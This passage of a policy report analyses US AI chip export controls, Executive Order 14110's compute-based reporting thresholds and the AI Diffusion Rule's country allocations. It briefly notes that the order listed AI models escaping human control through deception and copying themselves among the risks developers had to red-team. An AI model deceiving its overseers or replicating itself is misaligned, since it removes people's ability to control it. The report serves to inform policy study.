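| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
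| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. This is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and at that speed the chip would need a density of 3.2 to fall into the lower class. Nvidia stayed below both limits by keeping the large H100 die and cutting its arithmetic speed by 85 percent.

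Because the test no longer counted transfer speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s. The H20 also had more and faster memory than the standard H100, with 96 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35. A chip generating text has to read much of the model from memory for each new token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 could therefore compete with the H100 in some inference, though it was a poor substitute in training. Nvidia sold it in China without needing a license until April 2025.

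### More countries and Chinese firms abroad

The original rule applied to China, and a January 2023 amendment added Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023). The October 2023 revision extended the license requirement to all countries under a US arms embargo and to others that the United States lists over national security or missile concerns, apart from certain close partners. The additions included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS wanted to prevent diversion, the resale of legally exported chips to forbidden buyers, particularly through countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. It generally presumed approval for buyers in the newly added countries not under an arms embargo, so for them the license was mainly a way to check where chips were going.

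BIS also cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. To stop this, it introduced the license requirement for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. The requirement did not cover Chinese customers that rented chips, and BIS asked for comments on how to deal with that.

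### The December 2024 memory controls

TPP does not measure memory, which BIS addressed in another rule in December 2024. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory dies and placing them beside the processor. The rule required a license for stacks with a memory bandwidth density (data speed divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, has a density of about 7 GB/s per square millimeter. BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

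The new limit targeted China's own chip industry. Huawei and other Chinese designers could have processors made in China, but they depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The rule did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its 96 gigabytes of HBM, while a Chinese competitor needed a license to buy the same memory separately.

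### A limit on speed but not on number

None of these chip thresholds limited how many permitted chips a Chinese company could buy. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. Measured by TPP, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, three times the allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule later proposed for most countries.

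It takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100, and together they draw almost four times the power, at 400 watts each against the H100's 700. As with the computer clusters of the 1990s, the limit made a given amount of compute more expensive but didn't cap the total a buyer could get if they could afford it. The supercomputer control could in principle have stopped the largest purchases, since about 4,500 H20s in one place reach its threshold of 200 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but it depended on what the seller knew about the buyer's plans.

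BIS gave several reasons for concentrating on a narrow class of products. It wanted civilian trade with China to continue, and told commenters that "focused controls" restricted only what national security required. China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military made it hard to tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones, which favored rules based on the product rather than the buyer. BIS also chose "key gateway items" that China needed and could not make itself. It wanted to act quickly because a delay of six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A limit on individual chips suited these aims because sellers could apply it immediately, whereas a quota would have required counting every delivery.

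That reasoning works only if chips below the limit are much less useful for the purposes that worried BIS. The H800 plainly failed that condition, and the H20 met it better for training than for inference. Buyers could also still stockpile permitted chips.

In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas on a different approach, limiting how many chips could work together. A manufacturer might let up to 256 AI chips communicate at full speed but build the hardware so that the group could exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside it. BIS suggested it could exempt such products from the chip limits. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, one group would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of what training DeepSeek-V3 required. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent and for estimates of their development time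 and cost.

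## Reports on large training runs and clusters, 2023–January 2025

On October 30, 2023, the same month BIS rewrote its chip limits for China, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from American companies that developed very large models or owned very large clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and gather information about it.

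### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The first duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, were useful in many contexts, and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

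Nobody can test a model for these abilities before training it, so the order set numerical thresholds for models and clusters that applied until Commerce defined its own technical conditions. The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

| What triggered a report | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | 101,000 chips for 29 days |
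| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | 101 chips for 29 days |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with networking above 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) | 101,000 chips |

The biological threshold covered models trained on sequences such as DNA and proteins. These models are much smaller than general language models, but they may help someone design a pathogen. The company EvolutionaryScale released a protein model, ESM3, in June 2024 that took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold.

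Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected both against theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, wrote guidance on such tests, a developer had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

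### Whether the two numbers match

A cluster at the threshold, about 101,000 H100s, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40 percent utilization. It reaches the training threshold in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

A cluster just large enough to report could therefore train a model just large enough to report in about a month. This may be deliberate, since the order also used the two numbers together in its instructions on cloud providers, where a foreign customer's model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. But the order does not explain either figure, and these two limits would imply a training time of 11.6 days at full theoretical speed whatever the reason for choosing them.

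The match is also loose in practice. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 54 days, and about 54,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in that time. To cover every cluster that could train a reportable model in 90 days, the cluster threshold would have had to be about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the one in the order. Developers using smaller clusters still had to report the model itself. There was no such requirement for foreign customers of cloud providers, who could have reached 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s in 58 days without meeting the cluster condition.

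### The survey and the proposed quarterly reports

On January 26, 2024, before it had written a rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the new requirement three days later.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would send a short notice every quarter listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had filed a notice but had nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

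Because each notice covered plans for the next six months, most plans would have appeared in two notices. A notice due on April 15 covered plans up to October 15, and the July notice covered those up to the following January. A company that decided on a run in late April could in theory have finished it before the July notice, but few developers can arrange 100,000 chips that quickly.

BIS also changed what counted:

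| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
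| Location | A single data center | No such condition |

BIS gave no reason for raising the networking threshold, but it probably wanted to exclude ordinary data centers whose networks are too slow for training large models. H100 clusters typically have about 400 Gbit/s per chip and would have met either threshold, while clusters built from the older A100 usually had 200 and would have met only the lower one. The higher threshold would also have exempted a cluster of any size with 200 Gbit/s links, although slower links would have made training less efficient. Neither document specified whether to measure the speed per chip, per server or per cable.

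Under the order, an operator with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring data centers had no cluster to report, since each site reached only 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. By dropping the single-site condition, the proposal would have counted the two as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second if a fast enough network joined them.

By specifying "without sparsity", BIS settled a question that could halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, had used Nvidia's advertised figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which assumes sparsity. At that speed, about 50,500 H100s reach the threshold. But BIS still did not specify a bit length, and an H100 can reach the same speed without sparsity in 8-bit arithmetic. Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in September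 2024. The cluster's peak speed was 1 percent below the threshold at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. TPP, which BIS already used for chips, avoids this problem.

The training threshold had a similar ambiguity. If a developer spent 9 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 on further training, the model would clearly have exceeded 10^26 under the order. But the proposal counted training runs and defined a run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, so the developer might have argued that it had carried out two smaller runs.

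BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. In a public comment, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule because it would burden developers, could stifle innovation and would put proprietary information at risk. The complaint about burden is weak if BIS's estimate was right, since 5,000 hours divided among 15 large technology companies is about 333 hours each. The concern about proprietary information is more serious. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, though the Defense Production Act generally forbids the government from publishing it.

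### Compute as a first filter

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds at all. She questioned whether the number of operations is a sensible way to choose which models the government should know about.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the practice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and argued that governments should use it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and tests of each model would help decide what precautions it needed. Sastry and colleagues also supported reports on large-scale compute use, so that governments could see what developers were doing. Section 4.2 roughly followed this plan, since crossing the threshold led only to questions and requests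 for test results.

The main advantage of using compute as the measure is that a developer can calculate the total before a run begins, from the size of the cluster and the planned number of days, whereas a test of abilities needs at least a partly trained model. Outsiders such as a cloud provider can also roughly check the figure. A high threshold spares universities and small companies, because reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

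A filter can still miss dangerous models. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a specialized model may be dangerous at a small size, which is why the order set a separate threshold for biology. Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed. This works better for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers have to do some paperwork, than for dangerous models below it, which never reach the stage at which anyone asks for test results.

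It is also unclear whether the thresholds should be raised or lowered. BIS expected more companies to cross them over time and wrote that revisions might limit the number of companies that did, which implies raising the thresholds. If training runs doubled in size every six months, the rate that Sastry and colleagues reported, developers would go from a run the size of Llama 3.1 to one above 10^26 in about eight months. But if a threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of ability, improving algorithms are a reason to lower it. Officials faced a related choice over supercomputers in the 1990s and kept raising the limit. Legislators in the European Union and several US states nevertheless adopted their own training-compute thresholds.

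### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

The government's authority came from section 705 of the Act, in Title VII. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know, BIS said, how many companies could supply such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. BIS said the government also had to prepare defense companies for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons.

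Critics thought the reporting duty stretched a law about production. Chilson (2024) told a House committee in March 2024 that section 4.2 misused the Act. The Washington Times (2024) reported his warning that the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production. At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina called the reporting duty illegal and cited the attorneys general of 20 states. The member added that the country was not at war and that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no natural end.

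The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, called the main public arguments against the order "legally dubious". The text of section 705 supports that view. The power in the passage that BIS relied on does not depend on a war or an emergency, and a duty to report does not restrict anyone's production. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* also describes the Act as a collection of many powers, some potentially broad.

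The objection is stronger against how the government used section 705. BIS had mostly used it for one-time surveys of particular industries, and its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. Indefinite reporting requirements were unusual, as acknowledged in the memorandum, which also cited President George H. W. Bush's 1992 objection that peacetime surveys of American companies under the section intruded on business owners. A count of clusters fits easily into a study of industrial capacity, but tests of whether a model can copy itself are harder to connect to defense production. BIS could still reasonably say that the military needs to know whether its suppliers' models are safe.

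Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order ended six months later without a ruling. It was still relevant as a precedent in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged that Biden's order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all. But he thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which can compel companies to accept contracts and is far more coercive than a power to collect information.

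### Foreign customers of cloud providers

The reports on domestic developers would not have covered a Chinese or French developer that rented American chips. Section 4.2 therefore also directed Commerce to propose that US cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs. This needed a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. An emergency concerning foreign cyberattacks had been in force since 2015. President Donald Trump had already used the Act in January 2021 to order identity checks on foreign cloud customers, after hackers had rented American servers and moved on before investigators could trace them.

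The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two tasks in one proposal on January 29. Providers would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it, making it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies.

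A provider that knew, or had strong reason to believe, that a foreign customer was going to train a sufficiently large model would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of AI chip and the measures protecting the model weights. The duty would also apply if a customer changed its plans midway, or if an American company invested in a foreign developer through cloud credits. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would report to the US provider, which would pass the information on and cut off resellers that refused to comply. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

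The proposal did not set a threshold number of operations. It covered models that could help with cyberattacks and left the technical conditions, which might include an amount of training compute, to later notices. It also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its definition of a US provider, so a customer might have avoided a report by renting from a subsidiary's data center abroad.

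Business groups mainly criticized the identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF agreed with the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers, but expected the rules to fail, create privacy risks for customers, and make US providers less competitive. BIS had tried to limit the burden by offering exemptions to providers with good anti-abuse programs and by not requiring national identity numbers.

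The doubts about effectiveness are most convincing when applied to hackers, who can rent a few servers under a stolen name. Someone who wants 100,000 networked chips for a month has to negotiate a very large contract, and the provider will normally want to know who is paying. Such a customer could still use a front company but would find it much harder to go unnoticed.

### The end of the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden orders, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the same order and date. Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to undo anything that conflicted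 with the new policy.

The January 2024 survey was therefore the only known round of reporting under section 4.2. BIS confirmed collecting information this way but did not publish the answers or the number of companies that replied. Most answers about models probably concerned plans, because BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

Neither proposal had become a final rule when the order ended. The quarterly reports were still only a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the cloud rule as still a proposal in March 2025. By then, the order authorizing its part on training runs had ended, but Trump's 2021 order still authorized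 the identity checks. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further step after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024.

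## Caps on each country's total computing power, January–May 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump revoked the reporting order, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export the most powerful class of AI chips to any country. Buyers outside the embargoed countries could get chips in several ways, most of which capped the amount. Exporters had until May 15 to comply.

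Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. BIS now wanted to influence where the largest clusters were located, because it expected developers to train leading models on clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. It thought that chips or model weights kept abroad might reach China through theft or resale. BIS still wanted to allow some large clusters abroad, because American developers might need data centers there to serve their customers and because it expected friendly countries to find uses for AI that American companies would miss.

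### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Ten of the allies were in the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places that had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. A company could import chips into any of these countries without applying for a license if it and its ultimate parent were both based in the group. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, did not qualify.

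For the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, formed a middle group. They included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the other 17 members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal.

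### Allocations and exemptions

The table converts the main quantities into H100s. The last column shows how long that many H100s in one cluster would take to perform 10^26 16-bit operations at 40 percent utilization.

| Provision | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation for each middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 59 days |
| Largest allocation after a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 29 days |
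| Yearly exemption for each buyer | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Advance certification for buyers in the allied group | 253,000,000 | 16,000 | 6 months |

The country allocation was a total for all three years. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. Every middle-group country had the same allocation whatever its population, which came to one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India.

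BIS wrote that this policy would let middle-group countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". That was only roughly true in early 2025, because one company with a country's whole allocation could have reached 10^26 operations in two months. The description would have become more accurate by 2027 as leading models grew.

BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if that country's government promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS had listed no such countries when it published the rule. An exporter that wanted to exceed an allocation could name foreign officials for the US government to approach.

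The yearly exemption was for buyers who needed far fewer chips than it takes to train a leading model. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get more chips by ordering through its subsidiaries. The exemption also did not cover sales through distributors. But the seller had to rely on the buyer's signed statement about what it had received from other sellers, so ten front companies with no visible common owner could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year. Those chips would apparently not have counted against the country's allocation, because BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed.

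Buyers in the allied group had to certify that they would not pass chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a closed model with 10^26 operations. If a buyer was receiving a total of 253,000,000 TPP, the seller had to send the certification to BIS before making its first shipment.

Chips in factories and warehouses were also exempt, so that assembling servers for export would not use up a country's allocation.

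### Approved operators

A data center company could avoid the country allocation by becoming a "validated end user". BIS offered two kinds of this authorization, universal and national.

Only companies based in the allied group could apply for the universal authorization, which covered data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, the company had to keep most of its computing power in the allied group:

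- it could place no more than 25 percent of its total outside the group;
- it could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group;
- an American company could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

An American company that owned 1 million H100-equivalents, counting its parent and subsidiaries, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to place all 250,000.

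The national authorization was open to companies from any country that was not under embargo, and each one covered a single host country. It came with a ceiling on the company's total computing power there:

| Period | Ceiling per company in each country (TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
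| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS said these caps were about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The round numbers in the last column suggest that BIS set the caps in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

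Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. Five of them could together have had 1.6 million H100s there in 2027, or 32 times the default allocation of 50,000. The default limit, which dominated the public debate, therefore applied mainly to buyers without an authorization and gave them a strong reason to seek one.

Approved operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and undergo an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. Operators had to vet staff and turn away anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military. They also had to end any dependence on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment, so a company could not keep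 its authorization if it combined Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Twice a year, each operator had to report the number and type of chips at every facility, including those it had lost or resold. National operators also had to list their customers. A universal operator had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS's *Part 748*, which codified these requirements, also required operators to allow on-site reviews and gave BIS the power to suspend or revoke an authorization.

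Applicants for the national authorization had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips exchanged signals with secure servers nearby. A reply within one millisecond shows that a chip is less than 150 kilometers from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

### The weights of closed models

The rule also introduced a license requirement for exporting the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published them, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS applied a presumption of denial to recipients based outside the allied group. Companies based inside it needed no license and could store the weights in any country not under embargo if the facility was secure enough.

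BIS was stricter with weights than with chips because a thief who copies a model once can send it anywhere. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already available around the world. The count included all later training, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into several runs. The proposal for quarterly reports might have allowed that.

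Open models were exempt. BIS knew of none above 10^26 operations and judged that their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. They could also raise the threshold for closed models, because BIS saw no point in guarding a model that was weaker than one anybody could download. In effect,

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and *C*,

where *C* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. If *C* were 3 × 10^26, a developer could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a license. Better algorithms would lower *C* and better open models would raise it, so officials would have had to keep estimating it.

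The control also applied to foreign developers. If a company in Brazil trained a model on Nvidia chips, the weights fell under US law as a product of American technology. But the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could still send prompts to an American model.

Data centers that stored controlled weights had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, its users were to have access only to narrow functions, such as answering prompts. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second.

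These precautions could make it harder to steal American models, but they did not prevent Chinese companies from training their own. DeepSeek-V3, released a few weeks before the rule, took only about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations to train.

### A data center with 60,000 H100s

Suppose that a cloud company wants to install 60,000 H100s in Poland. Their combined TPP is

60,000 × 15,832 = 949,920,000,

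which is 20 percent more than Poland's entire allocation.

| Route | Would 60,000 H100s fit? | What the chips count against |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exemption | No, only 1,700 a year | The buyer's yearly limit |
| Ordinary license | No, Poland's allocation is about 10,100 too small | Poland's allocation |
| Ordinary license after Poland's allocation is doubled | Yes, with 39,800 left for everyone else | Poland's allocation |
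| National authorization | Yes, from the third quarter of 2025 | The company's own ceiling in Poland |
| Universal authorization | Yes, if the company owns at least 857,000 H100-equivalents worldwide | The company's 7, 25 and 50 percent limits |

A Polish company would want the national authorization. In the second quarter of 2025 its ceiling would be 420,000 TPP too low, so it would have to wait until July to install the last 27 chips. Other buyers in Poland could still import up to 49,900 H100s under ordinary licenses, because approved operators did not use up the country's allocation. The company might first need its government to reach an agreement with the United States. One passage of the rule required this agreement for the national authorization, while under another the United States only might seek one.

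A very large American company could use its universal authorization instead. A company with fewer than 857,000 H100-equivalents in total would exceed the 7 percent limit, but it could apply for a national authorization in Poland.

The text was less clear about whether the allocation applied to an American company that had no authorization and applied for a license instead. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for any company based in the allied group, with no ceiling, but the next applied the allocation to all shipments to a middle-group country. BIS stated on its information page that any chips licensed to a company without an authorization would count against the host country's allocation. It did not say whether those chips would stop counting if the company later received an authorization.

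The finished data center could perform 10^26 operations in 49 days. The operator could rent it out for inference and for training smaller models, but could not use it to train a closed model above the threshold without permission from BIS. The rule therefore mainly limited how such a company used the chips, and BIS would have had to rely on records and inspections to check compliance.

### Keeping count in a growing market

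BIS planned to track each country's allocation by adding up what it had licensed, and to publish the totals on a web page. Each license application had to cover one country and include a purchase order, which prevented companies from reserving part of an allocation without a real sale. Licenses would normally expire after a year. In January 2025 BIS announced that it was counting from January 1, and it later changed the date to January 13.

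This method measures the computing power BIS has permitted, which can differ from what a country has. Broken or resold chips were supposed to stop counting, but while approved operators had to report such losses twice a year, ordinary license holders had no such duty. Smuggled chips would not appear in the count. The operators' reports were also too infrequent for ceilings that changed every quarter. A company with 60,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 would exceed its ceiling of 40,000, but the ceiling would have risen to 80,000 by the time its next report was due in the summer.

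Market growth was the bigger difficulty. Epoch AI found that worldwide sales of AI compute have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's purchases had grown at that rate and it had used half its allocation in 2025, it would have used up the rest by about mid-2026. To make the allocation last until the end of 2027 at that growth rate, it could have bought only about 5,100 H100s in 2025.

Newer chips would have used up a country's allocation even faster. Each B300 has a TPP of 60,000, so the three-year allocation would have covered about 13,200 of them, or about 180 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, those B300s are equivalent to only about 33,000 H100s.

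The ceilings for approved operators suited the market better. Those for national operators would have tripled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, grown about 2.7-fold over the following year, and then stayed flat for the rest of 2027. Those for universal operators were set as percentages, so they would have risen as each company grew. BIS and three departments would have reviewed the allocations annually, but they had made no commitments beyond 2027.

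The government of a middle-group country could give assurances and ask for a doubled allocation, enough for roughly nine more months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. It could gain far more by attracting approved operators, since each brought its own ceiling. It could also lobby to join the allied group or buy Chinese chips, though operators that depended on those chips could not get an authorization. It had no formal power to decide which companies used its allocation, and a foreign cloud company that applied early could have taken most of it.

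### Supporters and opponents

BIS's main argument for a worldwide license requirement was that it could not stop diversion by watching only a few countries. The requirement would let officials see where chips were going and attach security conditions. BIS also wanted time to study each new generation of models before the most powerful weights and clusters spread. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for two changes. It wanted middle-group countries with secure data centers to be able to obtain more chips through government agreements, and it wanted the yearly exemption of 1,700 H100s reduced because smugglers could exploit it.

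On the day the rule came out, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote that the government had drafted it in secret, that it would weaken American competitiveness, and that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The last complaint was exaggerated, because BIS had extended an existing license exception to all countries except those under embargo so that sellers of gaming chips would not need to apply for licenses.

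Cloud companies objected most to the ceilings. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, warned that the rule would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the limits on the middle group would make customers in friendly countries doubt that they could rely on American suppliers and push them toward China.

China could not have filled the gap quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, mostly for Chinese customers. Smith's point about trust is stronger, because a government planning data centers for the 2030s may look for other suppliers well before it reaches its cap.

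The European Union had a particular grievance because the rule put some members of its single market in the allied group and excluded others. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had published its two criteria for the allied group but did not explain how any excluded country had failed to meet them.

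The Federal Register's record for the rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), lists 67 public comments by mid-May.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS gave three reasons: the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries.

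The diplomatic reason was the strongest, because so many friendly countries were in the middle group. The complaint about burdens was plausible for data center operators, though less so for exporters. BIS had estimated in January that the rule would add only 800 submissions, but that estimate did not cover the cost of audits, guards and secure buildings. The effect on innovation is harder to judge. The rule set no ceiling on American companies' chips inside the United States, so it would have affected those companies mainly through lost sales and limits on their data centers abroad.

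The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register. BIS also promised a replacement but, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, gave no timeline or indication of its contents.

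The text stayed in the regulations for more than a year after the announcement. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements* still contained the instruction for exporters to calculate TPP separately for each country with an allocation.

This left exporters unsure which requirements still applied, particularly when supplying Chinese companies in countries that had needed no license before 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that, according to the agency, the 2023 license requirement for supplying those companies still applied.

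## Volume conditions and a draft based on cluster size, May 2025–March 2026

After the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the United States had no general formula for how many chips a friendly country could buy. The Trump administration negotiated quantities with individual governments and companies. In January 2026 it added a volume limit to its licensing policy for China, and in March it withdrew a draft that would have required stricter review for large clusters than for small ones.

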